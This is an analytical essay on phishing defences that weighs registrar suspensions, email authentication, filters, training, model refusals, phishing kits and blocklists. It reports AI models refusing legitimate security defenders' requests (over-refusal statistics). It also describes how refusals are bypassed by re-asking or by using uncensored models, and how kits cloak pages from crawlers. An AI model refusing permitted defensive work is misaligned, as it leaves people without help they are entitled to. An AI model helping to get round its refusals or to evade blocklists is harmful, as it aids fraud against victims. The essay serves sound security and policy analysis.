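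The most serious cases that ARTICLE 19 describes involve political speech. In 2017 Spanish police raided the registry for .cat, the ending for Catalan-language sites, and ordered it to block domains about the independence referendum. In 2020 India's registry disabled without warning the domains of youth groups campaigning against a change to environmental law. In 2025 Nicaragua's registry suspended independent news sites, including some whose journalists were in exile.

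These cases show how much harm a suspension can do, but none of them grew out of a rule against phishing. A government that can send police into a registry does not need a rule requiring registrars to check for linked phishing domains. The European laws are better evidence for ARTICLE 19's worry, because lawmakers there took a power from one field and reused it in another. A narrow rule on phishing could still make later extensions easier, especially if registrars build faster systems for suspending names.

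CircleID's *Procedural Resilience or Technological Rigidity* (2026), a reply to ARTICLE 19, asks whether a heavy emphasis on legal procedure still protects users against fast, AI-driven attacks. Speed and fair treatment conflict less if the appeal comes after the suspension. A registrar could take down a fake bank at once and restore the name quickly if the owner shows that the suspension was a mistake. But a bakery whose hacked site was suspended for a day would still lose that day's orders, so the registrar would still need to look for signs of hacking before acting.

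One of ARTICLE 19's interviewees said that ICANN's contracts do not currently require registrars or registries to give customers a way to challenge a suspension. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* calls for clear ways to challenge these decisions. NetBeacon, which also proposed the checks on linked domains, included an appeal mechanism among its five suggestions to ICANN, but ICANN chose linked domains and automated bulk buying as its first two topics.

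## The case for stopping it in email and browsers

A mail provider that wrongly suspects a message does much less damage than a registrar that wrongly suspends a domain. If the provider moves the Northline notice to a spam folder, the recipient can still find it there, and nobody else's website or email stops working. A browser warning leaves the page online. But mail providers and browsers act only after the attacker has a message, an address and a list of victims.

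Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most defences against misuse belong on the way to the victim. Their March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, which O'Keefe was answering, uses phishing as its first example.

### An ordinary email

In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. But they argue that the text of such an email contains nothing malicious. In their example, the email mentions an urgent project deadline and asks the recipient to click a link or open an attachment, as real colleagues do every day. The harm lies in the linked page or the attachment, and the attacker has no reason to show either to the model.

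The model therefore lacks the information it would need to tell whether an email is for phishing, and training can't supply it. It could only be sure of never writing a phishing email by refusing to write any emails. Fixing every jailbreak wouldn't solve this problem, because someone who asks for a polite email about a deadline has no safeguard to get around.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that defences should focus on the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of bad web addresses, which they say have become "pretty good" over a couple of decades. They still see some value in work by AI companies, which they think can review an account's past requests far more easily than they can build safety into the model. They concede that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society.

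The argument works well for the email but less well for the fake page. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that models never have access to the fake page, but models wrote such pages when Ji and colleagues asked them to imitate well-known login pages. A model still cannot determine where its user will put the page, but few people outside a bank need a working copy of the bank's login form.

The argument also applies to mail filters that read only the text of a message. If the text of a phishing email is ordinary, such a filter can't detect the phishing any better than the model that wrote the email could. To do better, a filter needs other evidence, such as the sender's history, the link, or the fact that thousands of other people received the same message.

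The security specialist Eric Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion about models for a different reason. His July 2026 draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that open-weight models lose little ability when people remove their safety training, and that nobody can recall them after release. At best, refusals by the big AI companies force a well-funded attacker to supply computers and accept slightly worse results. Rescorla therefore wants policy to focus on what attackers do with the output.

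But Rescorla doubts that anyone can reliably police distribution either. Malicious content travels through the same channels as everything else, and the best tools for detecting AI-made content have very high error rates. Attackers can also test their content against a detector and revise it until it passes. Rescorla sees more promise in proving what is genuine. Phone companies already use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate the number a call comes from. Rescorla would like systems that also identify the caller by name, and clearer warnings about unauthenticated calls.

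Rescorla's doubts mostly concern fake images, false news and cloned voices. In one of the draft's examples, a mother paid $15,000 in 2025 after someone used a deepfake of her daughter to claim the daughter was in legal trouble. Phishing emails are easier to police because most contain a link that a scanner can follow. Email already has sender authentication much like the kind Rescorla wants for calls, which gives some evidence of how much such a system can do.

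### What authentication proves

Email was designed without any check on the "From" line, so a sender could put any address there. Three standards now make this harder, all using records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) summarises their purpose as verifying that mail comes unaltered from authorised infrastructure.

Suppose the real courier owns the domain northline.example. The attacker sends a notice from a rented server and writes parcels@northline.example on the From line.

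The recipient's mail provider can first apply the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). Besides the From line, an email has a usually hidden return address for delivery failures. The provider checks whether the owner of the domain in that return address has authorised the sending server. The attacker can pass this check by using a return address at a domain they own.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's server adds a digital signature to the message using a secret key, and the provider verifies it with a public key from the signing domain's DNS records. A valid signature shows that the message was signed with the domain's key and that the signed parts have not changed since. The attacker does not have Northline's key but can sign with a key for their own domain.

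The third standard, DMARC, deals with this trick by requiring the domain on the From line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Here the From line shows Northline's domain, but both checks passed for the attacker's domain, so the message fails DMARC. The provider then looks up the policy Northline has published, in which Northline can ask providers to reject such messages, quarantine them (usually in the spam folder) or take no action.

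The attacker can avoid all of this by buying northline-redelivery.example, publishing the right records and sending the notice from there. Every check then passes, because the message really did come from that domain. The standards verify which domain sent a message, not whether its owner delivers parcels. Many mail apps also show the sender's chosen name more prominently than the address, so the recipient may notice only "Northline Deliveries".

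Authentication is still useful, because it stops the attacker from using Northline's own domain and lets the provider reliably link a domain to its history. Providers judge a sender's reputation by how long the domain has been sending mail, how much it sends and how often recipients mark its messages as spam. A domain that is two days old and sends 10,000 parcel notices does not look like an established courier. The attacker can get around this by using another sender's good reputation, either by breaking into the bakery's email account or by sending through a large commercial service, as in the June campaign that Microsoft described.

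The provider can also examine the message and its links. Rozema and Davis describe company mail gateways that inspect the text and technical headers, then rewrite each link so that a click goes through the gateway first. The gateway can then check the page when the recipient clicks, which matters if the attacker kept the page harmless until the messages arrived. After delivery, security staff review messages that employees report, add confirmed threats to blocklists and adjust the filters.

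### What the rules for large senders changed

For years, many legitimate companies did not set up authentication properly, which made it risky for providers to block mail that failed the checks. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, since February 2024 anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google counts all messages from the same primary domain together, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by using subdomains. In November 2025, Google began to enforce the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks them. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for large senders to consumer Outlook addresses in May 2025.

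Google's rules greatly reduced unauthenticated mail to Gmail. An earlier requirement that all mail to Gmail have some form of authentication cut the unauthenticated messages users received by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. After the 2024 rules, such messages fell by a further 65%, or 265 billion in a year, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

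These figures do not show how much phishing the rules prevented. Part of the drop in unauthenticated mail was probably due to forgeries that stopped arriving, but part came from honest companies that fixed their settings and kept sending. An attacker who set up authentication records for northline-redelivery.example would also have lowered the count.

The rules do not guarantee that Northline's own name is protected either. Large senders must publish a DMARC policy, but Suped's *What are the recent changes to Google's bulk sender guidelines* explains that the weakest one, "none", is enough. Northline could therefore comply without asking any provider to block forged messages, though a provider might block them anyway on other evidence.

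Google said in October 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At that rate, up to about 15 million could still get through each day. The 99.9% figure also combines phishing with ordinary spam, which is far more common and may be easier to catch, so Gmail could stop a considerably smaller share of phishing emails.

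### How well filters catch AI-written mail

Filters learned many of their textual clues from emails written by people, often badly. In *SoK*, a survey of research on AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested whether those clues still work. They ran ten detectors, five from academia and five from industry, on phishing and legitimate emails, some written by people and some by language models. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 means it sorted every email correctly and 0 means it did no better than guessing. The score falls both when a detector misses phishing and when it flags legitimate mail.

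Nine of the ten detectors did worse on the AI-written emails than on the human-written ones. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The exception, Email Agent, improved from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor.

The human-written and AI-written emails came from different collections, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with who wrote them. Two narrower comparisons help address this problem. One tested different ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages with a language model. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the model mostly swapped in synonyms but only 0.46 when it rephrased the messages more freely. The fraud was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the wording.

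In the other comparison, only the model that wrote the emails changed. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, while a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. But both had overall scores of about 0.20 on those emails, so XGBoost evidently flagged a lot of legitimate mail as well.

Chen and colleagues also took phishing messages that SecureNet had caught and compared those that a second detector, Phishing V3, missed with those it caught. The missed messages were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent language, depending on the model that wrote them. They also contained fewer requests to log in or submit information. A conversational style made no clear difference. An attacker may therefore gain more by having a model tone down "verify your account within 30 minutes" than by having it only correct the spelling.

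All ten detectors relied mainly on text, and Chen and colleagues note that they could not include the other signals a working mail service has. The results therefore show how much text has weakened as evidence of phishing, but they do not establish that Gmail misses a similar share of AI-written phishing.

Toth, Bisztray and Gruschka (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, cite an earlier test in which detection became substantially less accurate after a language model rephrased the phishing emails. The test covered two commercial filters, Gmail's and Proofpoint's, as well as SpamAssassin. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) suggests why. It found that AI-written phishing emails resembled legitimate ones more closely in wording and meaning than older phishing emails did. But one of its collections of older phishing dates from 2005,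 and phishing written by people has surely improved since then too.

Unlike some other tests, *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that a trained detector was effective against AI-written phishing when the text was carefully cleaned first. The researchers tested it on only 88 such emails, which they selected by hand from about 300 because the models' safeguards had made many of the others unconvincing. An attacker with an uncensored model would not have that problem.

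### Language models as filters

Mail providers can use language models too. Toth and colleagues cite several studies in which general-purpose models matched or beat detectors trained specifically for phishing and spam. A model can assess what the sender is requesting as well as the wording, so rephrasing a message might be less effective at evading detection.

How well a model blocks phishing depends heavily on its instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models with ten sets of standing instructions. Under each set, the models decided whether to follow or block the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing messages with real malicious links. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. A company that tells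 its email assistant to be quick and helpful could lose most of its phishing protection without noticing.

An email filter should be judged by how much legitimate mail it blocks as well as how much phishing it catches. Litvak's best instructions caught 93.7% of phishing while blocking 3.8% of legitimate emails. That is good for an experiment but hard to live with, since someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would lose about two of them. Only four of 110 combinations of model and instructions still looked attractive once Litvak penalised high rates of wrongly blocked mail.

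The best instructions worked largely by telling the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. An attacker who owns northline-redelivery.example can send the email from it and link to it. When Litvak tried 73 phishing emails of this kind, the share caught using the optimised instructions fell by as much as half. The models' written reasoning often listed the matching domains as evidence that the message was legitimate. The models had followed their instructions correctly, but a match shows only that the same party controls the address and the link, which is much the same limit that DMARC has.

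The check can also wrongly flag legitimate email. In Litvak's main test, 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains. But businesses often send links to outside meeting tools or shared documents, and the false alarm rate rose sharply on a separate set of such emails.

Litvak thinks a model needs outside facts to close this gap, such as the age of the domain, reports of known threats, or the result of opening the link on an isolated computer. This seems right, and it weakens the case for relying on the mail provider alone, because the age of northline-redelivery.example comes from registration records and the registrar keeps the best evidence about who bought it.

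### The person reading the message

When a phishing email gets past the filter, the recipient has to recognise it, so many employers train their staff and test them with simulated phishing emails. If this training worked well, the defences at the last stage before the theft would be much stronger than the filters alone.

Rozema and Davis tested this at an American financial technology company with 12,511 employees. They randomly assigned 6,023 people to video lectures with a quiz, 6,026 to the same lectures plus interactive exercises, and 462 to a control group that received no training until the study was over. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

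Training made no statistically significant difference to how many people clicked or how many reported the email. The researchers rated each email's difficulty on a scale from NIST, the American standards agency, based on how many visible flaws it had and how well its story fit the recipient's work. Difficulty mattered far more than training, with a click rate of 7% for easy emails and 15% for hard ones. That is worrying if AI models help attackers remove flaws and fit the story to the victim.

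The control group had only 462 people, about one in ten of whom clicked, so chance alone could shift its click rate by nearly three percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore cannot rule out a small benefit from training, though it makes a large one unlikely. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an early poster from the project covering about 4,000 employees, had announced that "Training has an impact!" and cited a 37% increase in reporting after interactive training. That effect did not hold up in the full results.

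A larger trial had a similar result. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 hospital employees through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Those who clicked saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the control group. The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. One likely reason is that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

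That selection problem affects much of the evidence on training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university. About 20% of people who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the paper still estimated that clicking and seeing the training page made another click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. Some page designs largely removed this effect, including those that encouraged people to report suspicious messages.

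Companies that sell training publish much better results. KnowBe4 says the share of employees who fall for its simulations drops by 86% after a year, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A before-and-after comparison like this can mislead if the later emails are easier or the most careless employees have left. The randomised trials avoid both problems, so they deserve more weight.

Employees are more useful as a source of warnings. In 36% to 55% of the campaigns that Rozema and Davis analysed, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked it. A security team that acted at once could have removed the message from everyone else's inbox. Training did not significantly improve early reporting either, and reporting depends on a team being ready to respond. Someone reading a parcel notice at home has no such team.

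### Texts, chats and advertisements

Attackers can also avoid email by sending text messages. Americans lost $470 million to text-message scams in 2024, more than five times as much as in 2020, according to FTC figures in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026). The review describes commercial tools as not robust enough, and finds that blocklists work poorly because attackers keep changing their messages and links. It also finds that research has focused on automated detection, with much less work on defences in the phone network.

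A filter has little to examine in a text message about a parcel, which may contain only one sentence and a shortened link. Text messaging also has no equivalent of DMARC to show the recipient which company sent the message. STIR/SHAKEN was built for voice calls, and it can confirm the caller's number but not whether the caller is honest.

Attackers can use one channel to avoid the controls on another. Chen and colleagues describe phishing emails that replace the link with a QR code, which hides the address from a filter that reads only text. The recipient scans the code with a phone, often outside the employer's network protections. In one experiment they cite, people responded to these codes about as often as to ordinary links, despite the extra step.

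End-to-end encrypted chat leaves the service with less evidence, because only the sender and recipient can read a message. The service cannot scan the text or the link on its own servers, but it can still see that a new account is contacting hundreds of strangers, and recipients can report what they receive. Such evidence can be valuable. WhatsApp encrypts its messages this way, and a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate the scam network in Poipet.

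An advertising platform can read every advertisement and open its link before showing the advertisement to anyone. It also knows who paid. But an attacker can change the linked page after the review, and the platform earns money from each advertisement it accepts, so it has a reason to keep reviews quick.

Links from all these channels usually open in a browser, so a browser control can cover those that a mail filter cannot. The browser can check the address against a blocklist and also examine the page itself. A CAPTCHA may stop a mail scanner from reaching the fake page, but the page loads in the victim's browser once the victim solves the CAPTCHA. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the page is the malicious part, the browser is a good place to detect it.

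The browser can also protect a password without detecting that the page is malicious. A password manager normally offers a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it, so it would offer nothing on northline-redelivery.example. The user can still type the password by hand. This protection also does little for card numbers, which people expect to enter on sites they have never visited.

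## How much refusals take away from a phisher

If a model refuses the Northline attacker, who then gets an equally good page elsewhere in five minutes, the refusal delays the attacker by five minutes and protects nobody. We therefore need to know how often models refuse, and whether the attackers they refuse end up worse off.

### What 30,192 requests produced

Ji and colleagues sent 14 models 30,192 requests for copies of the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, an American bank. The models answered 96.8% of the requests. Of the pages that displayed, 38.7% stored a password, which works out at 36% of all requests.

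The models differ widely, which these averages don't show. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows how many requests led to an answer, to a page with the brand's name on it, and to a page that stored the password. People have modified the "uncensored" models so that they no longer refuse.

| Model | Answered | Showed the brand's name | Stored the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 81% | 8% | 27% |
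| GPT 4.1 | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 96% | 70% |
| Llama 4 | over 99% | 80% | 78% |
| Six small open-weight models | 96% | 84% | 27% |
| Four small uncensored models | over 99% | 78% | 18% |

GPT 5 refuses only somewhat more often than GPT 4.1, but the pages the two models produce differ much more. GPT 5 answered 402 of 518 requests for a PayPal page (78%), but only 11 of those pages, or about 2% of requests, carried PayPal's name, compared with 380 of 518 for GPT 4.1. Most of GPT 5's pages were generic login forms. In 347 cases across the four brands, its code sent the visitor on to a real website without saving the password. Ji and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI trained GPT 5 to do this, but a page that doesn't save the password would be about as useful to an attacker as a refusal.

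An attacker who insisted on using GPT 5 would need about 47 requests to get each page with PayPal's name on it. At an average of 93 seconds and 71 cents per page, that comes to more than an hour and about $33. But an attacker who knows a little about web pages would take the first generic form and type "PayPal" at the top.

Refusal rates can also exaggerate the protection, because an attacker can ask again. GPT 5 refused 22% of the PayPal requests. If its refusals were independent, it would refuse the same person three times in a row only about 1% of the time. Refusals are not fully independent, since some requests are more obviously objectionable than others, but chance plays a part. Carrier Management (2025) republished a Reuters investigation in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings. A few minutes later, in a new session, it wrote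 the email in response to the same request. ChatGPT and Meta AI were inconsistent in a similar test, while Claude and Gemini refused every time.

The uncensored models answered almost everything, but only 18% of requests led to a working page, or 27% when the request openly asked for phishing. Sixty-one people compared generated pages side by side with the real ones and rated the likeness from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged 1.66 and GPT 4.1 averaged 3.05. This comparison is a harder test than a real attack, because a victim sees only the fake page.

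Models without safeguards may help attackers more than the uncensored models in the test did. Those were all small, with seven or eight billion parameters, which probably explains much of their poor work. Llama 4, which the researchers grouped with the commercial models, did far better, and Meta lets anyone download it. It needs much more powerful computers than the small models do, but an attacker can rent those.

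The results also describe older models. The version of GPT 5 in the test dates from November 2025, the other models are mostly older, and none of the 14 was a Claude model. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but they will probably also write better code when they don't refuse. The test did not measure the effect of account monitoring. A company that saw one customer request hundreds of copies of PayPal's login page could close the account, whether or not the model had refused. The researchers also regenerated 9,383 pages that looked faulty before they counted the results, so an attacker who accepted the first answer would do worse than the table suggests.

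### What a phishing kit already offers

A model that produces a working fake page adds to the danger only if the attacker could not easily get one elsewhere. This added danger is called marginal risk. For fake login pages, the obvious other source is a phishing kit.

Ji and colleagues took their 64 real kits from a collection of 4,409 that covers July 2021 to March 2025. Of the 64, 37 worked (57.8%) and 14 failed. The researchers could not judge the other 13 because nobody had filled in the address to which the kit should send stolen data. An attacker would fill it in before using the kit, so it seems fairer to leave those 13 out, which raises the success rate to 73%. GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 still beat that rate, with 90% and 79% of their displayed pages working, but Gemini, at 71%, no longer does.

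The kits also reproduced the brand's logo more often, in 42% of cases compared with 18% for the models' pages, because a kit usually includes a copy of the real image while a model tries to redraw it in code. The real logo can also make a kit's page easier to detect. Phishpedia, which recognises brands by their logos, caught 53% of the kits' pages but only 15.5% of the models'. The pages it missed often lacked a recognisable logo, which may also make people suspicious.

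A good kit does more than store a password. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. The kits covered 23 languages, and 77 of them imitated postal or delivery services, as the Northline attacker wants to do. Almost half hid the fake page from automated scanners by blocking visitors from addresses linked to security companies, search engines or universities. Many sent the stolen data straight to the criminal through Telegram. Over 101 days, the researchers collected 8,635 messages from the Telegram accounts that the kits used, including 425 one-time login codes and the details of 370 payment cards.

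Attackers could do all this before chatbots were common, and refusals don't prevent it. Ousat and colleagues found 589 of the kits they studied in a public collection. But many kits are crude. About 22% made no attempt to hide from scanners, and 126 used identical lists of addresses to block. This copying makes kits easier to recognise, so an attacker has some reason to want a new page from a model. Pages from models also resemble one another, however. In Ji and colleagues' test, 73% of pages fell into the largest group of near-identical designs for the same model and brand.

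A model should help a phisher most where no kit exists. Kit makers concentrate on well-known brands, so an attacker who wants to imitate a small regional courier may have to build the page or adapt one made for another company. A model can copy any page it is shown. This advantage may be the main thing a refusal takes away from someone who cannot program, but Ji and colleagues' comparison does not measure it because they deliberately chose famous brands.

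### Whether AI-written messages get more clicks

The attacker also needs a message. Several research teams have sent AI-written phishing emails to people and counted how many clicked the link. Their results differ mainly because they compared the AI-written emails with different things.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial with 112 participants. Click rates were 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails, 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT, and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

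A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups. Human experts and a fully automated AI system each got 54% of recipients to click. AI with some human help got 56%, and an ordinary phishing email got 12%.

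The trial gives good evidence that a personal email beats ordinary spam, but much weaker evidence that the AI wrote as well as the experts. The AI system looked up each recipient online and wrote a separate email for each one, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Each group also had only about 25 people, so chance alone could move a result of 54% by almost 20 percentage points either way. The ordinary email was a weak comparison too, because it began as real spam that the researchers toned down until mail programs would accept it.

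The Reuters investigation included a trial on older people, which Heiding and Lermen (2025) describe in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. Reporters had picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, much as a criminal might. One volunteer who clicked was an 85-year-old retired doctor. He had recently given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees for a package, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

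The trial had no human-written emails for comparison. Reuters mentions a figure from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. The trial's 11% isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of volunteers, most of whom received more than one email. Counted per email, as Proofpoint does, the rate was 4.5%. The volunteers knew that they were in a study about emails and may have been unusually careful, so the trial doesn't show whether the AI's emails were better or worse than ordinary ones.

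### The largest trial

The best comparison comes from Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Some employees received a generic email, written by either a person or GPT-4o. Others received an email personalized with information from a web search for their email address.

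The generic emails did about equally well, with 4.1% of recipients clicking on the human-written one and 3.7% on GPT-4o's. When the emails were personalized, 10.0% of recipients clicked on the ones AI wrote and 24.2% on the ones written by a researcher with expertise in phishing. Only 100 people received the researcher's emails, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The trial found no advantage in having AI write the message for a mass mailing like Northline's. The attacker needs only one notice to send to everyone, and can copy it from a real courier. A refusal might inconvenience someone who writes poor English, but it probably doesn't prevent many thefts.

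AI makes more difference to personalized emails because it replaces a lot of work. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, which works out to about 29 minutes per click. The AI system took 45 seconds and cost about three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents per click. An attacker with thousands of targets could easily afford the AI but not the researcher.

Personalising the AI's emails probably raised the click rate by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and those people seem to click less often on any email. Among the employees who received a generic email and did have public information, about 7% clicked on GPT-4o's version and about 5% on the human-written one. Recipients of the AI's personalised emails were about one and a half to two times as likely to click as these employees.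 Only 300 people were sent each generic email, so the comparison groups were small and the true effect is uncertain.

More information about the target did not make the emails more effective either. About 6% of the people with the most public information about them clicked on the AI's personal emails, compared with more than 12% of the others. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details that would have made the email convincing.

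In the trial, the university warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful and lowered the click rates. It also let the emails past its spam filter, which would raise the click rates, but perhaps not by much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. In all these trials, a click only opened a page, so none of them measured how many people would have typed in a password.

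The personal emails matter most for judging refusals, because open-weight models wrote them on the researchers' own computers, where no AI company could see them. But the researchers used made-up examples from GPT-4o, a closed model, to train the model that wrote the emails, and in a small side test ChatGPT, also closed, compiled better profiles of people than the local models did. Refusals by the big companies might therefore have made these emails somewhat worse or harder to produce, but they would not have stopped the campaign.

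None of the trials measured long conversations with victims, where AI may help criminals more. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions convincingly, which a phishing kit cannot do. This suggests that ChatGPT was at least more convenient than the alternatives, but nobody has measured how much money the compounds would have lost without it.

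### When models refuse the wrong people

Refusals also hinder people with good reasons to ask, including those who defend computer systems. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models failed to help with 12.2% of the requests, although every request came from a defender.

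The 12.2% figure counts vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as plain refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls all of it "outright refusal", which overstates the finding. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

The models were least helpful with some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading system logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained a term such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Part of that gap may reflect the tasks rather than the wording, since people who analyse attacks have to use attackers' vocabulary.

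Models refused students more often when they explained that they were defenders. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's role, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the explanations from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is frustrating for honest users but partly reasonable, because an attacker can make the same claim and a model has no way to check it. Campbell and colleagues want models to take real authorisation into account, which would require evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified account.

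Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can switch to models without safeguards. Their study included no attackers, but the phishing evidence supports part of the argument, since attackers do have such models and can also use phishing kits. Defenders can switch too, though an employer may limit which models they use. The problem could be worse for automated security software, which might leave a task undone after a refusal, when a student could reword the question.

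None of these requests was about phishing, so the study does not measure how many honest people a model turns away when it refuses to write a parcel notice or copy a login page. Those people would include web designers, novelists, and firms that run phishing exercises for employers. AI companies have a commercial reason to keep such refusals rare. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies can attract users more easily.

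Producing a generic login form, as GPT 5 did, may hinder honest users less than refusing outright. A web designer who receives a working form without PayPal's name on it has most of what an honest project needs. A developer who works for PayPal would lose more, but could add the company's name and logo in a few minutes, as could a phisher with the same skills.

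## Whether blocklists and takedowns act before the victims arrive

Most phishers can still get a page and a message despite model refusals, so a lot depends on how soon somebody blocks or removes the page. A browser warning about the Northline page protects nobody if it appears only after the last victim has typed in a card number.

### How an address gets onto a blocklist

Most people rely on one of two blocklists without having chosen either. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google Safe Browsing, and Edge uses Microsoft SmartScreen.

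The operator of a list first has to learn that the Northline page exists. A recipient, the company the attacker is imitating, or a group such as APWG may report it, or the operator may find the address, for example in spam. A crawler, which is a program that opens pages automatically, then visits the address, and the operator's software checks whether the page is phishing. The operator has to be careful, because wrongly listing an honest business would block it in most of the world's browsers. If the software classifies the page as phishing, the operator adds the address to the list and browsers fetch the update.

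*PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) separates three ways a blocklist can fail. "Discovery" is whether the operator learns of a page at all. "Coverage" is the share of discovered pages that the operator lists while the fake content is still up, and "speed" is the time from discovery to listing. Because coverage and speed count only discovered pages, an operator can do very well on both and still miss most phishing.

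Browsers also take time to fetch updates. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) reports that they used to get new versions of Google's blocklist up to 30 minutes late. Google later let Chrome check addresses as people open them, but at the time of the paper, users had to switch this on.

Chrome can also check pages that are not on the list. Pourmohamad and colleagues studied versions of its code from 2019 to 2023 to learn how. The browser regularly downloads two small classifiers. One scores the address, wording and structure of each page, and the other scores its appearance. If either score passes a threshold, Chrome shows a warning and reports the address to Google. Google's servers then run their own check and, if it confirms the result, add the address to the list for all users. This can catch pages that a crawler misses, because the browser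 receives the page that the attacker shows to victims.

In the versions of Chrome the researchers tested, the checks inside the browser detected only 14% of phishing sites. They consistently missed pages without a login form, which might include Northline's request for a card number. An attacker could also defeat them by overloading a page with elements. In April 2023, 10% of the researchers' own test pages were on Google's list after an hour and 51% after a week, excluding pages that hid from crawlers, most of which were never listed. Chrome has changed since then, so the study is better evidence of how the system can fail than of how often it fails now.

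### Hiding from the crawler

If an attacker's server can tell a crawler from a victim, it can send them different pages, which is called cloaking. The Northline site might send its payment form to a phone in Ohio and an error message to Google's crawler. Many phishing kits come with cloaking built in. Besides blocking particular internet addresses, 439 of the 1,300 kits that Ousat and colleagues examined checked which browser the visitor claimed to be using. One kit also used the visitor's location to determine whether to show the fake page.

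*PhishTime* measured how well phishing pages can hide from blocklists. In 2019, with PayPal's permission, the researchers put up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal pages, reported them to blocklist operators and waited for warnings to appear. Google blocklisted 92.9% of the pages that made no attempt to hide, typically in just under an hour. Microsoft blocklisted a similar share but typically took nearly three hours.

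Simple tricks mostly delayed the blocklists. When the link passed through bit.ly, a link-shortening service, Google took about three hours to list the page behind it and missed 14% of such pages. Google listed none of the pages that used certain less common tricks, which made the visitor solve a CAPTCHA, move the mouse or answer a notification request before the fake form appeared. Microsoft caught 43% of the CAPTCHA pages, but none once the researchers also blocked the addresses of known crawlers.

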